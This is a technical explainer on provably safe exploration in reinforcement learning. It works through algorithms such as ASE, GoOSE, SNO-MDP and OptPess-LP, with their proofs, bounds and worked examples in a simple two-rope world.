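This rule would not work on the two ropes, because it adds states one at a time. Stepping back from high rope 1 either takes the agent home or leaves it on high rope 1, which is not yet in the set, so the rule would never add it. ASE avoids this circularity by starting with all the candidates and removing the bad ones.

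Bıyık and colleagues tested their method on two simulated robots that jump along a line. In one test, mud increasingly shortened the robot's jumps beyond a distance of 3 from the centre, and at a distance of 9 the robot could not move. A robot that jumped at random got stuck after a few actions, while the safe versions did not. In the other test, the danger was a slope too steep for the robot to climb back up. Random jumps were too short to take the robot into danger, and no method found the whole safe region within 600 actions. Both tests had one-dimensional states. Bıyık and colleagues note that their method has to explore the boundary of the safe set, which grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

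### Recent work that relaxes the requirement

Some recent methods keep the return requirement but make it less burdensome. Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, consider drones and racing cars whose dynamics are unknown. Each plan must end in a known safe set under every model that fits the data, but the vehicle can replan before it gets there. It therefore always has a way back but doesn't have to spend time returning. They prove that the vehicle becomes nearly optimal in finite time without resets. As with ASE, this standard of optimality leaves out some safe behaviour, because it includes only policies that the agent can reach by gradually changing ones it already knows to be safe.

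In *Safe Stochastic Explorer*, Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) assume that the robot's transition probabilities are known but the dangerous places are not. For worlds with finitely many states, they use almost the same procedure as ASE, keeping only states from which some action may lead back and cannot leave the candidate set, and repeating until nothing changes. This is too hard to compute for continuous worlds, so there they drop the requirement of a way back and require only that each move is very likely to end somewhere safe. They say the robot then stays safe at each instant but may be unable to finish its task.

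This relaxation removes both the return test and the guarantee that the set is closed, so the robot may face danger later unless it can stop where it is.

A more cautious alternative is to stop requiring a way back to the starting point but still require that the agent can stay within the set. Control engineers do this with control-invariant sets, which *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines as sets in which some policy can keep the system forever. Such a set can include a true safe island. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) addresses how to build and enlarge a probabilistic version of these sets from data when the transition probabilities are unknown but assumed to depend linearly on known features of each state and action.

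Closure alone keeps such an agent from harm, but the agent may still get stuck in a false island. Getting stuck matters much less if someone can move the agent. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) assumes that each run can start in any state but cannot be stopped before the task is finished. The agent must still visit only states from which it can stay safe forever, but getting stranded wastes only the rest of that run.

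## Choosing what to explore on the way to the goal

An ASE agent practises what it needs to certify its goal policy, which it may not follow until then. It could also enlarge its certified set safely by practising every available action until there was nothing left to learn, but much of that practice would concern places it has no reason to visit.

### From the plan to a practice list

To certify a new state-action pair as safe, the agent needs a safe way back. Ideally, it would gather data only about the actions on that way back, but it can't identify them until it has that data. Roderick and colleagues solve this problem by searching through all the actions that might lie on a way back, nearest first.

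Their Algorithm 3 directs the process:

1. Compute the goal policy and the goal set. If the goal set lies inside the certified set, stop.
2. Find the edge pairs, which are the uncertified pairs in the goal set whose states already belong to the certified set. This is where the plan leaves the certified set.
3. Run Algorithm 4 to find certified pairs worth practising. If there are any, stop and let the exploring policy practise them.
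4. If there are none, mark all the edge pairs as unsafe and go back to step 1.

Algorithm 4 is a breadth-first search. It examines the edge pairs, then the pairs one step further on, and so on. What it does with a pair depends on whether the agent knows that pair's support:

- If the pair's interval is wider than τ/2, its support is still uncertain. The algorithm puts every certified counterpart with Δ below τ/4 on the practice list.
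- Otherwise, the algorithm takes each possible next state and adds all the actions there to the next layer. It leaves out pairs that it has already examined and pairs that are certified or marked as unsafe.

The search stops after the first layer that yields something to practise, or when no layers are left. The table shows how the search might proceed in the two-rope world.

| Latest support learned | Edge pair | Nearest uncertain pairs | Practice list |
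|---|---|---|---|
| None | Hop at home | Hop at home | Walk at home |
| Hop at home | Hop at home | All three actions on high rope 1 | All three actions on low rope 1 |
| Back on high rope 1 | Walk on high rope 1 | Walk on high rope 1 | Walk on low rope 1 |
| Walk on high rope 1 | Walk on high rope 1 | All three actions on high rope 2; hop on high rope 1 | The same actions on the low rope |

In the second row, only stepping back leads home, but the agent can't tell that yet, so it earns exploration reward for practising any of the three actions. It will soon favour walking and stepping back, because these sometimes fail and leave it on low rope 1, where it can try again immediately, while a hop always takes it off that rope.

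Once the agent knows the possible outcomes of stepping back, it certifies that step and the hop at home together. The edge of the plan then moves to high rope 1. (The table assumes that the agent has learned from practice hops by then that hopping can fail, so it plans to walk.) This repeats until the agent has certified the plan as far as the goal platform.

### When nothing is left to practise

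Suppose now that stepping back from the second place on either rope can cause a fall. The agent certifies the hop at home and the step back from high rope 1 as before, and the edge pair is again the walk on high rope 1. From there the search spreads to high rope 2 and the goal platform, and the agent practises the counterpart of every action it finds. It eventually knows all the supports but still cannot certify the walk, because the only way back risks a fatal fall. The search finds no more uncertain pairs, so the agent marks the walk as unsafe and makes a new plan. Hopping across is also ruled out because it can be fatal, and the best remaining plan has a value of 0.

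If every outcome still has a probability of at least 0.3, this means trying each of ten actions 1,994 times, or about 20,000 tries in total. Certifying the crossing in the original world took about 14,000. Rejecting a plan can take more tries than accepting one, because one safe way back is enough to accept it, while rejecting it requires ruling out every way back the search can find.

The mark "unsafe" means only that the agent cannot show that it could return, so the word overstates the evidence. The agent never removes the mark.

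### Why the agent never discards a returnable pair

Permanently marking the wrong pair could make the agent lose its best plan. Lemma 9 rules this out if the intervals are admissible and the assumption about familiar ways back holds. Under that assumption, any returnable edge pair has a safe way back to the certified set, and every new pair along that way has a certified counterpart with Δ of at most τ/4.

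1. At least one pair on this way back is uncertain. If the agent knew all their supports, it would already have certified the whole route, including the edge pair, by Lemma 6.
2. Consider one possible trip along the way back, as far as the first uncertain pair. The search can follow this trip, because it starts from the edge pair and continues from each known pair to every possible outcome and every action available there.
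3. The search does not skip any pair on the trip. None is certified, because the trip has not yet reached the certified set. None is marked as unsafe, because all of them are returnable and, by induction, the agent has not marked a returnable pair before.
4. Unless the search has already found something else to practise, it reaches the uncertain pair and puts that pair's counterpart on the list.

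Either way, the list is not empty if any edge pair is returnable. So if the list is empty, none of the edge pairs is returnable, and the agent can safely mark all of them at once.

The practice must also be able to reduce the agent's uncertainty. By Lemma 8, if m, the cap on recorded tries, is large enough, the list never contains a pair the agent has already tried m times. After that many tries, the pair's own interval would be at most τ/4 wide. Adding a Δ of at most τ/4 gives at most τ/2, so the pair that this one stands in for would no longer be uncertain. With a smaller m, the agent could keep returning forever to an action whose results it no longer records.

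The assumption allows Δ to equal τ/4, but the published Algorithm 4 accepts only counterparts with Δ below τ/4. When Δ is exactly τ/4, the search could overlook the counterpart and the agent could discard a returnable pair. Changing "below" to "at most" in the algorithm fixes this.

### Why the replanning ends

Algorithm 4 examines each pair at most once, so it finishes in polynomial time (Lemma 7). Algorithm 3 cannot go on marking pairs and replanning forever, because every such pass marks at least one new pair (Lemma 10).

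If the goal set is not inside the certified set, there must be an edge pair. The plan starts in a certified state, and certified actions lead only to certified states, even in the optimistic model. The plan can therefore leave the certified set only by taking an uncertified action in a certified state.

That pair cannot already be marked, because a marked pair has a reward of −∞ in the goal policy's calculation. The agent can always get at least 0 by staying in the certified set, so the best plan never includes a marked pair.

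The marks are permanent, so the whole run has at most as many marking passes as there are pairs (27 in the two-rope world). When Algorithm 3 stops, the agent has either a fully certified plan or something useful to practise.

### Experiments on two sets of islands

Roderick and colleagues tested ASE in two simulated worlds, with five trials in each. The first is the grid of islands in which 60% of moves slip to one side. The agent starts on an island surrounded by four smaller 5 × 5 islands, one of which contains the goal. Strips of dangerous cells, each one cell wide, separate the starting island from the others. The agent can move one cell or jump two in any of four directions. In a dangerous cell, every action has a reward of −1 and ends the episode.

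The second world is a platform game with three islands. The agent chooses a horizontal speed and whether to jump. It has no control while in the air, so a bad jump makes the penalty unavoidable some steps before it arrives. Only jumps from concrete are long enough to reach the next island.

No earlier algorithm combined provable safety with the pursuit of reward in unknown, stochastic environments, so Roderick and colleagues had to build their own safe baselines. They restricted R-Max and ε-greedy to certified actions and let both use analogies to enlarge the certified set. They also built "Undirected ASE", which changes one line of ASE's Algorithm 3 so that the edge pairs are all the uncertified state-action pairs in certified states, whether or not the plan uses them.

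None of these safe agents entered an unsafe state, unlike plain MBIE, R-Max and ε-greedy. Among the plain agents, directed exploration alone avoided many unsafe states. In the grid world, MBIE entered 85 on average, about one-sixtieth as many as R-Max. The counts for ε-greedy depend partly on how long the agent runs, because it never stops taking random actions. The share of random actions fell from 100% to 10% over the first 5,000 steps in the grid world, or 20,000 in the game, then stayed at 10%.

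The safe agents' lack of failures is only weak evidence that their failure probability is small, because an agent that failed in 45% of its runs would still get through five runs without a failure about 5% of the time. The argument for a small failure probability depends on the theorem, and the experiments mainly show that the algorithm works as intended in worlds that fit its assumptions.

To measure efficiency, Roderick and colleagues counted the steps on which an agent's action was worth at least 0.01 less than the best safe action. ASE took far fewer such steps than any other safe agent in both worlds. Its advantage over Undirected ASE must come from looking only at the edge of the plan, because the two agents share the same safety test, search and analogies. In the platform game, ASE practised only on the right-hand side of the first island, where the surface is concrete, as it is on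 all of the other two islands. Safe R-Max practised all over the first island.

The theorem does not reflect this gain. Its bound on the number of poor steps is large enough to cover practising everything, and Roderick and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that ASE will practise less.

Optimism also gives little direction at the start. Until the agent has data about the actions outside its initial safe set, a rope in the wrong direction looks as promising as one in the right direction. Both test worlds suit ASE because practising an action in one place teaches the agent about the same action in many others. ASE could reduce exploration by less in worlds with fewer analogies.

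### GoOSE: certifying another algorithm's proposals

GoOSE, the add-on that checks another algorithm's suggestions in deterministic worlds, also learns about safety only where the goal requires it. To judge each suggestion, it keeps two sets of decisions. In a world with states, a decision is a state to visit.

Let l(z) and u(z) be the lower and upper ends of the interval for the safety value at z, and let a decision be safe if its value is at least 0. A new decision x enters the pessimistic set if some z already in the set satisfies

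l(z) − L·d(x, z) ≥ 0,

where d is distance and L is a Lipschitz constant. It enters the optimistic set if

u(z) − L·d(x, z) − ε ≥ 0,

where ε is the accuracy the user asks for. Both sets also require a way there and back. The agent may visit only the pessimistic set, and the other algorithm may make suggestions only from the optimistic set.

Suppose L = 1, ε = 0.1, and the suggestion x is 0.5 away from z. If the interval at z runs from 0.2 to 0.9, x passes the optimistic test but not the pessimistic one, so GoOSE keeps measuring. If the interval shrinks to between 0.6 and 0.7, x is certified. If it shrinks to between 0.3 and 0.4, x fails both tests. Unless x passes the optimistic test through another decision, it then drops out of the optimistic set and GoOSE gets a new suggestion. Once an interval is no wider than ε, any decision that passes the optimistic test through z also passes the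 pessimistic one, because l(z) is at least u(z) − ε. With enough measurements, every suggestion is therefore either certified or removed from the optimistic set.

GoOSE ranks the decisions whose safety is uncertain by a user-defined priority, such as closeness to a possible path to the suggestion. It picks the highest-ranked decision that a safe measurement might certify as safe. Of the safe places where a measurement might certify that decision, it measures the one whose safety value is most uncertain. If all priorities are equal, this reduces to SafeMDP's undirected exploration.

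Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, GoOSE never visits an unsafe decision, whatever the priority. They also prove an upper limit on the number of safety measurements. This limit grows with the number of decisions the agent could safely reach, and it roughly quadruples when ε is halved. Apart from these measurements, the other algorithm makes the same decisions as it would if it were given the safe set at the start, provided that its suggestions depend only on its data. The limit is a worst case that allows for full exploration, so here too only experiments show the benefit of directing exploration toward the goal.

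In 800 random grid worlds, SafeMDP needed about 2.5 times as many measurements as GoOSE to find a first safe path to a fixed goal. Turchetta and colleagues then simulated a rover on maps of 16 places on Mars, with four start-goal pairs on each. They also tested SafeExpOpt-MDP, a 2018 algorithm that pursues reward within the safe region but does not explore specifically to learn about safety, and may never find a path even if one exists. The table gives averages relative to SafeMDP.

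| Mars maps, SafeMDP = 100% | GoOSE | SafeExpOpt-MDP |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements before the first path | 30.0% | 38.4% |
| Cost of travel while exploring | 12.7% | 0.7% |
| Computing time per iteration | 37.8% | 518% |

The agent travelled further with GoOSE than with SafeExpOpt-MDP because GoOSE prioritized states to reduce the number of measurements, not the distance travelled. Turchetta and colleagues suggest giving distant states lower priority when travel needs to be limited.

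The theorem does not cover these runs, which used a fixed multiplier of 3 for the intervals and no Lipschitz constant. The Mars rover's model was also tuned with 1,000 measurements from random places on each map. Turchetta and colleagues say these could come from satellite images. Newer work has since used GoOSE as a comparison method. For example, *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) tests GoOSE using UCB, an optimistic rule, to make the suggestions.

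### SNO-MDP: safety first, reward second

A simpler approach is to finish learning about safety before pursuing reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Wachi and Sui, 2020) does this with SNO-MDP, an algorithm for settings where the agent knows where its actions lead but not the safety values or rewards. The agent first considers the states already certified as safe that might help to certify new ones, and repeatedly travels to the one with the most uncertain safety value. It then stays within the certified region and explores optimistically for reward.

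Separating the phases makes the proof easier because the safe region no longer changes once the agent starts to optimise reward. But the first phase ignores reward, so the agent may spend a long time checking the safety of states it has no reason to visit. Wachi and Sui therefore add a test for stopping early, called ES². The agent finds the best plan over all states that might still prove safe, assuming the lowest reward consistent with the data for each certified state and the highest for every other state. If this plan leads from every certified state to another certified state, the agent ends the first phase.

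For example, suppose the best certified place gives a reward of between 0.60 and 0.70 per step, and an uncertified place could give up to 0.65. The test compares 0.60 with 0.65, and the agent continues to explore because the uncertified place could be better. If more data raise the lower figure to 0.66, the uncertified place can no longer be better and the agent stops, even though whether that place is safe remains unknown. ASE needs no separate test, because it stops exploring as soon as its plan is certified.

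Wachi and Sui prove that SNO-MDP is safe with high probability and nearly optimal on all but a limited number of steps, and that both guarantees still hold with early stopping. The permitted loss of value includes a term for the remaining uncertainty about rewards, so stopping earlier weakens the near-optimality guarantee. A more practical version, P-ES², also weights each uncertified state by the estimated probability that it is safe. It keeps the safety guarantee but loses the near-optimality guarantee.

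The test used a 40 × 30 grid of Martian terrain, where slopes above 25° counted as unsafe and the reward was randomly generated. None of the algorithms took an unsafe action.

| Algorithm | Reward, relative to full knowledge |
|---|---|
| SNO-MDP with P-ES² | 0.81 |
| SNO-MDP with ES² | 0.78 |
| SafeExpOpt-MDP | 0.59 |
| SNO-MDP without early stopping | 0.49 |
| SafeMDP | 0.34 |

Without early stopping, SNO-MDP earned less than SafeExpOpt-MDP, which has no guarantee of near-optimal reward. SNO-MDP's guarantee covers all but a limited number of steps, so it is of little use to a rover whose mission ends before those steps are over. The version of SNO-MDP with the highest reward also lacked that guarantee. As in the GoOSE experiments, the confidence intervals used fixed multipliers instead of the ones in the theorems.

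Early stopping determines when the agent stops learning about safety, but not where it explores before then. In SNO-MDP's first phase, the agent still goes wherever the safety value is most uncertain, while in ASE and GoOSE the goal influences exploration from the start.

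## Why the agent does not stay cautious forever

An agent that never left its initial safe set would satisfy the safety half of Theorem 1, but it would earn no reward on the two ropes. The other half of the theorem rules this out by limiting the number of steps on which ASE does clearly worse than a safe agent could.

### Counting the poor steps

Roderick and colleagues call an algorithm Safe-PAC-MDP if, with probability at least 1 − δ, it never takes a harmful action and only a limited number of steps t satisfy

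V_alg(p_t) < V_safe(s_t) − ε.

Here V_alg(p_t) is the algorithm's expected discounted reward from step t onwards, given its whole history p_t. V_safe(s_t) is the safe-optimal policy's expected discounted reward from the same state, and ε is the tolerance. The limit must be polynomial in |S|, |A|, 1/ε, 1/δ, 1/(1 − γ), 1/τ and a travel time H_com. A "poor" step is one that satisfies the inequality.

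The inequality in the published definition is reversed, so it counts the good steps instead of the bad ones. By that definition, an agent that stayed cautious forever would pass with a count of zero, and a perfect agent would fail. The proof uses the version above, which agrees with Kakade's 2003 definition for ordinary learners, as restated in *Directed Exploration in PAC Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2018).

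A step can be poor without being a mistake. For example, an agent at home with a thousand practice steps ahead of it should be practising, but its expected discounted reward is almost 0, compared with 16.1 for the safe-optimal policy from the same state, so every such step is poor.

The proof compares the agent with the safe-optimal policy because the best policy overall may take risks. Suppose a hop on the high rope ended in a fatal fall only 1% of the time. Hopping from high rope 1 would then be worth 0.95 × (0.99 × 20 − 0.01 × 20) = 18.6, more than the 17.3 for walking. An agent that walked would do badly compared with the best policy overall. Roderick and colleagues define the safe-optimal policy as the best safe policy from the initial state, but their proof covers the best safe policy from the agent's current state.

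### A limited supply of new information

ASE ignores results for a state-action pair after m tries, so it records at most m|S||A| results in total. A step is informative if the agent takes a pair that it has tried fewer than m times. The certified set and the plan can change only after an informative step.

The proof shows, for each of the agent's three policies, that the agent either performs nearly as well as the safe-optimal policy or has a reasonable chance of taking an informative step soon.

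| Policy | Guarantee |
|---|---|
| Exploring | An informative step within about H²/c steps, with probability at least 1/2 |
| Switching | An informative step or arrival in the goal set within about H²/c steps, with probability at least 1/2 |
| Goal | Either a nearly optimal value now, or an informative step within H steps with probability at least ε(1 − γ)/4 |

H is a planning horizon, long enough that rewards beyond it hardly matter, and c is a constant of at most 1/4.

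### Exploring and switching

Lemma 12 covers both cautious policies. Call the pairs that carry a reward of 1 in their planning the targets. The argument goes as follows:

1. By the assumption about travel times, some policy reaches a target within H_com steps with probability at least 1/2, without leaving the certified set. The agent plans with a special discount factor under which a reward H_com steps away keeps a share c of its value. That policy is therefore worth at least c/2.
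2. The agent follows the best policy under its optimistic model, so in that model its own policy is worth at least c/2 too.
3. The model is almost exact for pairs with m tries. At most c/8 of the predicted value can come from errors about these pairs, and at most another c/8 from rewards more than H steps away. At least c/4 must come from a real chance of reaching a target or an insufficiently tried pair within H steps.
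4. The proof bounds the value of that chance by 2H times its probability, so the probability is at least c/(8H).

The agent can try again after a failure, so it succeeds with probability at least 1/2 within a number of steps proportional to H²/c. When it is exploring, reaching a target gives it new information, because the practice list contains only pairs tried fewer than m times.

The theorem and the lemma give the special discount factor as c^(1/H), but the proof needs c^(1/H_com). With c = 1/4 and H = 46, the printed factor is 0.97, and rewards more than 46 steps away could be worth up to 8, but the third step of the argument requires them to be worth at most c/8, or 0.03.

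Lemma 12 gives a very conservative bound. With the same numbers, it guarantees a success probability of only 1 in 1,472 for each stretch of 46 steps, so it takes about 47,000 steps to guarantee an even chance of success. On the low rope, the agent can get from any place to any other in a handful of steps by walking or stepping back. The bound is this loose because the proof uses expected reward, which can be the same for an agent that often reaches a target once and for one that rarely reaches it but then stays there.

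### Following the goal policy

Lemma 13 shows that an agent following its goal policy continues to do so until it takes an informative step. If the agent has tried its current action m times, it knows the action's support exactly, and its optimistic model assigns positive probability to every outcome that can occur. The goal set contains every state the plan could reach under that model, so it contains the next state, and the agent does not switch policies.

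Lemma 14 shows that such an agent is either nearly optimal or likely to learn something. Let P be the probability of an informative step within the next H steps. If no such step occurs, the agent follows one fixed plan through pairs it knows well, and earns almost what its model predicts. That prediction is at least the value of the safe-optimal policy, apart from small errors, because the model is optimistic and the agent has never marked a returnable pair as unsafe. Otherwise, the agent may earn less than predicted, but the difference is at most 2/(1 − γ). The lemma combines these into

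V_alg(p_t) ≥ V_safe(s_t) − ε/2 − 2P/(1 − γ).

With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the largest possible difference is 20. If P is at most 0.0025, the last term is at most 0.05 and the agent is within 0.1 of the safe-optimal policy. If P is larger, the agent may perform badly, but it has at least a 1 in 400 chance of taking an informative step within the next H steps.

The errors in the published proof of Lemma 14 add up to ε instead of ε/2. Using slightly narrower intervals and a slightly longer horizon fixes this without changing the form of the bound.

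### Why the cautious phases end

Each cautious stretch has at least a fixed chance of success, meaning that it leads to an informative step or a return to the goal set. The agent can take at most m|S||A| informative steps. It can return to the goal set at most m|S||A| + 1 times, because by Lemma 13 it follows its goal policy after each return until the next informative step. The number of successes is therefore limited, so with high probability the number of cautious stretches is limited too.

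Poor stretches under the goal policy also use up informative steps, but more slowly. Each has a chance of at least ε(1 − γ)/4 of producing one, so the agent may go through about 4/(ε(1 − γ)) such stretches for every result it records. The theorem's bound on the number of poor steps is

O( H · m|S||A| · 1/(ε(1 − γ)) · ln(1/δ) ).

The bound does not restrict when the poor steps occur. An agent could follow its plan for a million steps, then learn something in a rarely visited state, change its plan and have to practise again. *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (2020) distinguishes this kind of guarantee, which counts poor performance over an unlimited run, from one in which the learner eventually stops and returns a good policy. ASE has only the first kind, so nothing indicates when the last poor step has passed.

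### How long a journey may take

An ordinary learner can find out about an action by trying it on the spot, but an ASE agent may have to travel to a safe counterpart, practise there and travel back. This is why the analysis assumes that H_com, a bound on travel time, is polynomial in |S| and |A|. H_com is the number of steps that gives the agent at least an even chance of completing any trip within any communicating set.

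The assumption has to cover every communicating set because the agent may use only the routes it has certified so far. On the two ropes, the agent has a better than even chance of getting from the low platform to the goal platform in eight steps. In a set where it could leave the low rope only by hopping from low rope 1 and falling onto the mat, the same trip would take 15 steps.

As an example of a world that violates the assumption, the ASE paper describes a row of places where every action moves the agent forward or backward with equal probability. Travelling n places there takes about n² steps, which is polynomial and so allowed, not exponential as the paper states. The assumption fails when the agent is more likely to move backward than forward whatever it does. The table gives the expected number of steps for an agent that starts at a wall, where its first step is always forward.

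| Distance | Forward with probability 3/4 | Forward with probability 1/2 | Forward with probability 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 places | 18.5 | 100 | about 89,000 |
| 20 places | 38.5 | 400 | about 5.2 billion |

In the last column, each additional place roughly triples the time, so the total grows like 3ⁿ. Roderick and colleagues consider violations contrived, but a robot climbing loose gravel could slide back on three steps out of four. Such a robot would still be safe under ASE, but it might never get back to the place where it could use what it had learned.

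### The bound for the two ropes

To see how large the bound is, take the two-rope world with ε = 0.1, γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.05, and set all the unspecified constants to one. The horizon is the larger of two numbers:

H = max{ H_com ln H_com, (1/(1 − γ)) ln(1/(ε(1 − γ))) }.

With H_com = 15, these are 41 and 46, so H = 46. The required accuracy of the agent's estimates is

ε̃ = min(τ, ε(1 − γ)², 1/H²) = min(0.3, 0.001, 0.00047) = 0.00047,

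and the number of recorded tries per pair is

m = |S|/ε̃² + (1/ε̃²) ln(|S||A|/ε̃).

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Recorded tries per pair, m | 90 million |
| Informative steps, m × 27 | 2.4 billion |
| Bound on the number of poor steps | 3.3 × 10¹³ |

At one step per second, that is about a million years. The published proof supports only a larger bound, because it allows about H²/c steps for each cautious stretch where the theorem's formula has only H. With c = 1/4, the corrected bound is about 6 × 10¹⁵ steps. Counting the cautious stretches separately would lower it to about 10¹⁴, because only stretches under the goal policy need the factor 1/(ε(1 − γ)).

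The agent would need less than a billionth as many steps as the bound allows. With m this large, each interval gets a smaller share of the permitted error, so certifying a pair takes about 2,800 tries instead of 1,847. Practising the seven actions needed for the crossing would take about 20,000 steps, or five and a half hours at one step per second.

Roderick and colleagues say they did not aim for a tight bound on the number of poor steps, and theirs is useless for deciding how long to train a robot. But any finite bound rules out an agent that practises forever or loops endlessly between home and the high rope. Because this bound is polynomial, the number of poor steps also does not grow exponentially with the size of the world, as it could if the agent had to test every possible plan.

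Much more is known about learning without a safety requirement. Lattimore and Hutter (2012), in *PAC Bounds for Discounted MDPs*, proved upper and lower bounds that match up to logarithmic factors when each action has at most two possible next states, as in the two-rope world. The ASE paper has no lower bound, so it leaves open how much of the 10¹³ is due to the safety requirement and how much to looseness in the proof.

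### More recent bounds

Bounds are much smaller for agents that know where their actions lead. Murali and colleagues prove that the exploration phase of CoLSAFE-MDP, their method for worlds with known moves but unknown dangers, ends within

D · |S| · N

steps. D is the longest trip the agent may need to make between certified states, and N is the number of measurements that brings the margin of error for a state down to a chosen level. On their 20 × 20 grid, D is 38 if no detours are needed, and a margin of 0.10 takes 97 measurements. The limit is then about 1.5 million steps.

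The policy that CoLSAFE-MDP then follows may be less impressive. Its loss is guaranteed to be at most twice the margin divided by 1 − γ, which is 20 for the paper's discount factor of 0.99. If rewards are at most 1, the highest possible value is 100, so the policy could lose up to a fifth of it. With the paper's settings, more data could not bring this bound below 16, because averaging over neighbouring cells leaves an error of up to 0.08.

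Other recent results concern unknown, random worlds but use weaker standards of safety. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, consider a learner that must keep its expected cost per episode below a limit b. If the policy it finally returns may exceed the limit by ε, about

|S||A|H³/ε²

episodes are enough, where H is now the length of an episode. This matches the known lower bound for learning with no safety limit, so here safety costs almost nothing extra. With nine states, three actions, episodes of 46 steps and ε = 0.1, it comes to about 260 million episodes, or 12 billion steps, again leaving out constants and logarithms.

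If the returned policy must not exceed the limit at all, the number of episodes rises to about

|S||A|H⁵/(ε²ζ²),

where ζ is the gap between the limit and the lowest expected cost that any policy can achieve. With ζ = 1, the same example takes about 560 billion episodes. Costs are never negative, so ζ cannot exceed b. As b approaches zero, which would mean tolerating no harm at all, the bound therefore grows without limit. Nor does either guarantee keep every training episode within the limit. Liu and colleagues add up costs over all episodes, so a cautious episode can make up for a dangerous one.

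*Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) shows that some of this cost is unavoidable when safety means keeping the chance of harm below a limit. It proves that, in the worst case, finding an exactly safe policy with probability at least 2/3 takes at least a constant times

|S||A| / ((1 − γ)ρ²)

samples, where ρ measures how much room the safety limit leaves. This holds even if every reward is zero and the learner can sample any action in any state without travelling there. The difficulty is to tell a risk just below the limit from one just above it. ASE never faces that question, because it permits no risk and only has to tell a probability of zero from one of at least τ.

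An agent can also learn first and become cautious later. In *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the learner may exceed its safety limit by a bounded amount in each episode of an initial phase, but with high probability it never exceeds the limit after that. The length of this phase grows with |S|²|A| and the fourth power of the episode length. ASE could not use such a phase, since a single fatal fall would end the learning.

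*Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) comes closer to ASE's pattern. Its learner starts with a policy known to be safe and falls back on it when necessary. The learner stays within its limit in every episode but uses the fallback only a logarithmic number of times.

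## Safety as a limit on expected cost

ASE's guarantee that it will never take a harmful action depends on a lot of prior knowledge. Many newer proofs need less because they allow some harm. They require only that the expected cost of each episode, such as the expected number of falls, stays within a limit.

### Constrained Markov decision processes

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is a Markov decision process with a cost function c and a budget d. Learning usually takes place in episodes of H steps, and after each episode someone returns the agent to the start. The aim is to find the policy with the highest expected reward among those that satisfy

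E[ c(s₁, a₁) + c(s₂, a₂) + … + c(s_H, a_H) ] ≤ d.

Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021) point out in *DOPE* that the best policy within a cost budget may have to choose actions at random. If a shortcut causes an average of 0.02 falls per episode and the budget is 0.01, the best policy takes the shortcut with probability one half. The usual recursive equation for the value of an action cannot produce such a policy, because the cost allowed in one state depends on the cost incurred in others. The agent can instead solve a linear program whose unknowns are how often it takes each action in each state at each step.

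| | ASE | Expected-cost methods |
|---|---|---|
| Starting knowledge about safety | A safe set of state-action pairs | A policy that is within budget |
| What the agent certifies | A closed set of pairs | A policy |
| Test | Every possible outcome leaves a certified action | A pessimistic estimate of the expected cost is at most d |
| Harm allowed | None | d per episode on average |

Because episodes have a fixed length, overlooking a rare outcome changes the estimated expected cost only slightly, and a small safety margin covers the error. The agent therefore doesn't need to know any action's exact support or a minimum transition probability.

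An agent with a limit on expected cost can also learn without analogies. A policy that takes a dangerous action with a tiny probability may still be within the limit, so the agent can learn about the action by occasionally trying it. ASE could never learn about a hop on the high rope this way.

The agent needs a baseline policy that is known to satisfy the limit, d. Bura and colleagues call this assumption necessary because even the first episode has to satisfy the limit. The baseline doesn't have to be good at the task, so in the two-rope world it could be to stay at home. But its expected cost, d₀, must be strictly below d, because a baseline that reached the limit would leave no room to try anything else.

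### How OptPess-LP stays within budget

Earlier optimistic algorithms for CMDPs learned efficiently but exceeded the budget during learning, by a total that could keep growing with the number of episodes. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) presents OptPess-LP, which avoids this and uses optimistic estimates of rewards and pessimistic estimates of costs. The states and actions are finite, and the agent has to learn the transitions, rewards and costs, all of which may differ from one step of the episode to the next.

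For each state-action pair at each step, the agent keeps average observations and a margin of error

β = √(Z/N), with Z = ln(16|S|²|A|HK/δ),

where N is the number of tries so far (or 1 if there are none) and K is the total number of episodes. Before each episode it does the following:

1. It adds (1 + H|S|)β to the estimated cost of every pair.
2. It computes the baseline's expected cost with these raised costs. If the result is at least (d + d₀)/2, halfway between the baseline's true cost and the budget, it follows the baseline for this episode.
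3. Otherwise, it considers every policy whose expected cost, computed in the same way, is at most d. Among these it follows the one with the highest expected reward, after adding a large bonus for pairs it has rarely tried.

The proof of safety depends on the size of the amount added in the first step. With probability at least 1 − δ, every estimate is within its margin. The estimated cost of a pair is then too low by at most β, and the estimated probability of each next state is off by at most β. The probability errors add up to at most |S|β over all next states. An episode cannot cost more than H, so misjudging where an action leads changes the expected cost by at most H|S|β. The added amount covers both the cost error and this change at every step of the episode, so a policy that passes the test is within budget. The baseline is within budget by assumption.

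In a modified two-rope world, a hop on the high rope ends in a fatal fall only 1% of the time. A fall has a cost of 1, an episode lasts 20 steps, and the budget is 0.01 falls per episode. The baseline policy stays at home, which has a true cost of zero. With δ = 0.05 and K set to 100 trillion episodes, an untried action has a pessimistic cost of about 1,230, even though a fall has a cost of only 1. When the baseline first passes its test, its pessimistic cost is half the budget. The other half allows the agent to try one new action with a probability of about four in a million. As the agent gathers data on that action, the margin shrinks and the permitted probability rises.

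### What the gap between baseline and budget buys

The gap d − d₀ determines how quickly the agent can start learning and how much reward it loses. The baseline passes its test only when its margin of error is below half the gap. Margins shrink with the square root of the number of tries, so halving the gap quadruples the wait. In the example, the formulas keep the agent at home for about 24 trillion episodes. In general, if the gap is at most 1, the number of baseline episodes is at most about

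H⁴|S|³|A| / (d − d₀)²,

leaving out constants and logarithms.

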